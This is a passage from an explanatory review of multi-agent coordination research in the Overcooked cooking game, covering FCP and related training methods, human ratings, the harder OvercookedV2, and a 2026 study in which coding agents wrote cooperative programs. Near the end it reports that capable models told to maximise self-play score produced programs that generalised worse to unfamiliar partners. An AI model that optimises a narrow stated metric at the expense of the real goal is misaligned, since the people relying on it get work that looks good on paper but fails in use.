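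Other results show that people's ratings of agents don't always match the scores. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, all four agents scored about the same in Ring, but people ranked FCP below HSP. They complained that the FCP agent would fetch a plate, wait beside the pot, and neither let them pass nor go around them when they blocked its path. DeepMind's FCP agent, by contrast, had moved more than its rivals in this layout. In Distant Tomato, people preferred HSP even though FCP scored at least as well.

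In the later studies, too, higher scores did not always come with better ratings. Adding GAMMA to BCP improved its ratings, although its average score in Multi-strategy Counter fell from 85.3 to 77.5, a drop that may be due to chance. GOAT scored 38% more than GAMMA in that kitchen, but people found it about as frustrating as the other agents.

Liang and colleagues point out that people can make up for a poor partner by doing more of the work themselves. This keeps the score up, so the extra effort shows only in the ratings. People's answers also depend on when they are asked. Yu and colleagues asked for rankings after free play, before anyone was trying for a high score. Liang and colleagues, like Kang and colleagues, asked for ratings right after each game, when a good result could easily have made the partner seem better.

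## What the result was taken to show, and how far the game can bear it

Strouse and colleagues took the experiment to support a general claim about training. They call a diverse set of training partners "the crux of the problem". On this view, an agent that has practised with enough different partners can treat a human as just another partner. Recordings of human play are only one source of variety, and they are costly and may raise privacy concerns. Researchers who can create enough variety in other ways do not need them.

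The claim covers only training. The team still used human recordings when choosing its agents, because one of the three simulated tests that guided the choice paired each agent with the human proxy. This probably changed little, since FCP also came first in the other two.

### The limits that the DeepMind team accepted

FCP needs a known, fixed reward because both stages of training use it. Overcooked has one, but most work that people want help with doesn't come with a score. Strouse and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents learn to help with a single task and don't learn to infer what people want in general. They expect FCP, like any method that doesn't use human data, to produce poor partners when people approach a task in a way that its reward fails to capture. Yu and colleagues later built such a case with their tomato soup kitchen.

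Strouse and colleagues also do not guarantee that an agent will act in line with its partner's preferences, intentions or welfare. The method does not rule out harmful goals either, for instance if the partner wants to hurt someone else. The participants' preference for FCP over BCP is weak evidence about these risks, because everyone in the experiment earned money for the same thing.

Although FCP trains agents without recordings of human play, Strouse and colleagues propose, as one remedy, collecting data on human preferences and using it to fine-tune and filter agents before release. This raises the question of whose preferences should count. They also suggest combining FCP's variety with BCP's human-like partners. They point to a 2021 study by Knott and colleagues, in which agents cooperated more robustly with unfamiliar agents after training with several cloned models instead of one.

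Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022) were more optimistic in a DeepMind overview, *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments*. They call FCP "a promising result" towards agents, such as robots and AI assistants, that can assist and cooperate with humans "in novel contexts". Three people worked on both the overview and the FCP paper, so this is not an outside assessment. The phrase "novel contexts" also goes beyond the evidence. The human partners were new to the agents, but the agents had trained in all five kitchens.

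### Shah: train for the task or for something broader?

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2019 study and commented on a draft of the FCP paper, discussed the paper in *Alignment Newsletter #169* (2021). Shah worked at DeepMind by then but was giving a personal view.

Shah saw BCP and FCP as representing two philosophies of building AI. The first is to train a system on the actual task, which here means playing with people or with models of people. The second is to train it on something more general that hopefully includes the actual task, such as playing with many kinds of partner. Developers of language models can likewise train a model on examples of one task, or train it on general internet text and then prompt it to do the task.

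Shah thought that recent years had shown the power of training systems broadly, but that the question was not settled because such systems are hard to direct at one task. An FCP agent never learns the quirks of human players, while a BCP agent could, at least in theory, learn and exploit them to work more efficiently. Shah also described a hybrid approach, in which a system is trained broadly and then fine-tuned on the task.

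The 2021 experiment was a weak test of Shah's objection, because the BCP agent had so little human data to learn quirks from. FCP could handle one quirk, people's habit of standing still, only because its training pool happened to include partners who did the same. A broad pool can't be relied on to cover every human habit, though. Liang and colleagues found a small benefit from adding human data to a varied pool, which fits Shah's hybrid approach.

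### Unfamiliar states or clashing habits?

Strouse and colleagues designed FCP to deal with partners who follow different conventions or have different levels of skill. Gessler and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, arguing that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked mostly because strangers bring about game states that the agents never saw in training and haven't learned to handle.

They first tried the agents from the 2019 study's public demonstration, including the one trained with a human model. Even in Cramped, the simplest kitchen, the agents struggled when a person did something unusual, such as leaving plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down. The agents could still have made soup in the usual way, so a clash of conventions did not cause the failure.

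A guessing game shows how this kind of failure can look like a coordination problem. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. If she presses button a, bulb 2a lights up for a cat and bulb 2a + 1 for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and has to name the animal. He can always get it right, whichever button Alice pressed, because even numbers mean cat and odd numbers mean dog. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, each Bob learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used and failed with other Alices. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with all of the self-play Alices.

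To find out how much of the problem in Overcooked is of this kind, the researchers trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from unusual starting positions:

1. Every pairing of the ten agents plays some games, and the researchers save every tenth state.
2. Each agent trains only with itself, but every episode starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The researchers repeat both steps ten times during training, collecting new states each time. The total amount of training is the same as for the ordinary agents.

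No agent ever trains with a different agent. The table shows average points in self-play and in cross-play within each group.

| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
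| Forced | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

Varied starts removed 87% of the gap in Forced, 58% in Circuit and 40% in Ring. Gessler and colleagues write that varied starts "nearly close" the gap on all layouts, which is true of Forced but not of Ring or Circuit. These reductions understate the improvement, because self-play scores also rose. In Ring, agents with varied starts scored 198 points with unfamiliar partners, almost as much as ordinary agents scored with copies of themselves, and no pairing failed completely.

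The largest remaining gap is in Ring, where the clash of conventions is easiest to see. Part of that gap may come from differences in skill. Some of the Ring agents found a better strategy, worth about 300 points, and a weaker partner would hold them back. But conventions probably still matter there. Gessler and colleagues think ordinary agents fail in Ring because it has two equally good strategies, each of which leads to states that agents using the other have never seen. The two explanations overlap, because how many points a clash loses depends on whether the cooks know how to recover from it.

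The experiment also doesn't fully separate new states from new partners. The saved states came from games between the same agents that later met in cross-play, so each agent had practised in situations that its future partners had helped to create. All ten agents drew their starting states from the same collection, which may have led them to play similarly.

Gessler and colleagues, whose experiments involved no people, conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination, which they define as cooperation between agents trained independently with the same method. In an appendix, they accept that the game was a challenging test of cooperation with partners who differ more in skill and strategy. Humans are such partners, so their argument is consistent with the 2021 scores but implies a different explanation for them.

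### What this could mean for the claim about diversity

FCP's untrained and half-trained partners may have helped mainly by widening the range of states that the agent saw. An untrained partner blocks corridors and leaves things in odd places, so the agent has to learn to make soup in those conditions. Neither team tested this explanation, but several results suggest it. In the simulated tests, removing these partners hurt performance far more than cutting the number of self-play agents to four. If clashing conventions had been the main obstacle, the number of separately trained partners should have mattered more.

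The two methods are also more alike than they look. Gessler and colleagues started collecting states before their agents were trained and continued as they improved, so the agents practised in situations that both beginners and better cooks create. FCP's agent met similar situations by playing with the beginners themselves. The Bob who succeeded in the guessing game had also trained with a random partner.

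However, a half-trained partner both creates unfamiliar states and plays less skillfully, so we can't tell from the 2021 results which of the two helped. A direct test would have people play with an FCP agent and with a self-play agent trained from varied starting states. If people scored equally well with both, variety among partners would be only one way of producing varied situations, and perhaps not the most efficient.

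Cross-Environment Co-Play gives this idea some support, since the varied kitchens it trains in also produce varied situations. It beat FCP when paired with people, and also in cross-play on the five original layouts, none of which it had trained on. But the gain can't be credited to varied kitchens alone, because the method also added a prediction task and kept a pool of self-play partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that those partners did develop distinct conventions.

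### A harder version of the game

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which being prepared for any state is not enough. In their experiments, cooks start in random places and see only two cells in each direction. The required recipe varies, and often only one cook can see it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. There are three types of kitchen, each with two layouts:

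- In **Grounded Coordination**, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to make it. The first can press a button that reveals the recipe, but this costs points.
- In **Test-Time Protocol**, there is no such button. The cooks learn only whether a delivery was correct, so they have to work out a code as they play.
- In **Demo Cook**, there is neither a button nor feedback. The cook who knows the recipe can show it by putting ingredients into the pot.

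Self-play agents invented signals, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter, that unfamiliar partners did not understand. Varied starts helped in some layouts but did not solve the problem. Of the four methods that Gessler and colleagues tested, FCP had the best cross-play score in the four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time Protocol layouts and the worst in both Demo Cook layouts. Its best cross-play score was only 46 points, or about two soups. Its pool came from just eight self-play agents, and the researchers say a larger pool might have helped. FCP agents also scored no more than 95 points with copies of themselves, so unfamiliar partners were not their only problem.

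Chirra and colleagues got much higher scores in November 2026 with coding agents, which are language models that can write and run code. Each agent received a description of the game and instructions to write, within two hours, a program that controls the cooks and cooperates well with independently written partners. The agent had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code, and it could test its program only in self-play. The finished programs played without help from the language model. The table compares average cross-play scores, with the figures for the older methods taken from Gessler and colleagues.

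| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | FCP | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | 23 | 177 | 218 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 13 | 211 | 203 |

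MEP and GAMMA, the two newer methods that had outscored FCP when playing with people, did poorly here too. MEP reached 83 points in one layout, and GAMMA never exceeded 17. Programs written by different language models also worked well together.

The models' training data may have included information about OvercookedV2, but this is unlikely to explain the results. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts, and none of the four models that Chirra and colleagues questioned could reproduce one exactly. Coding agents also did well in two new layouts that the researchers designed. The instructions mattered more, because when Chirra and colleagues changed them to ask for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play.

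These results count against the view that an agent must train with a diverse set of partners before it can cooperate with strangers. The coding agents had no such set, although Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test its program. The results don't show that human data is unnecessary, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing. The results fit Shah's second philosophy better, in which developers train a system broadly and then apply it to a task.

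In OvercookedV2, the programs never played with people, only with programs from other runs and other language models, whose shared background may have helped them understand one another. The closest Chirra and colleagues came to testing with human partners was in the card game Hanabi, where they used bots that had learned from human games or followed human players' conventions. They warn against treating any of their results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in the real world.
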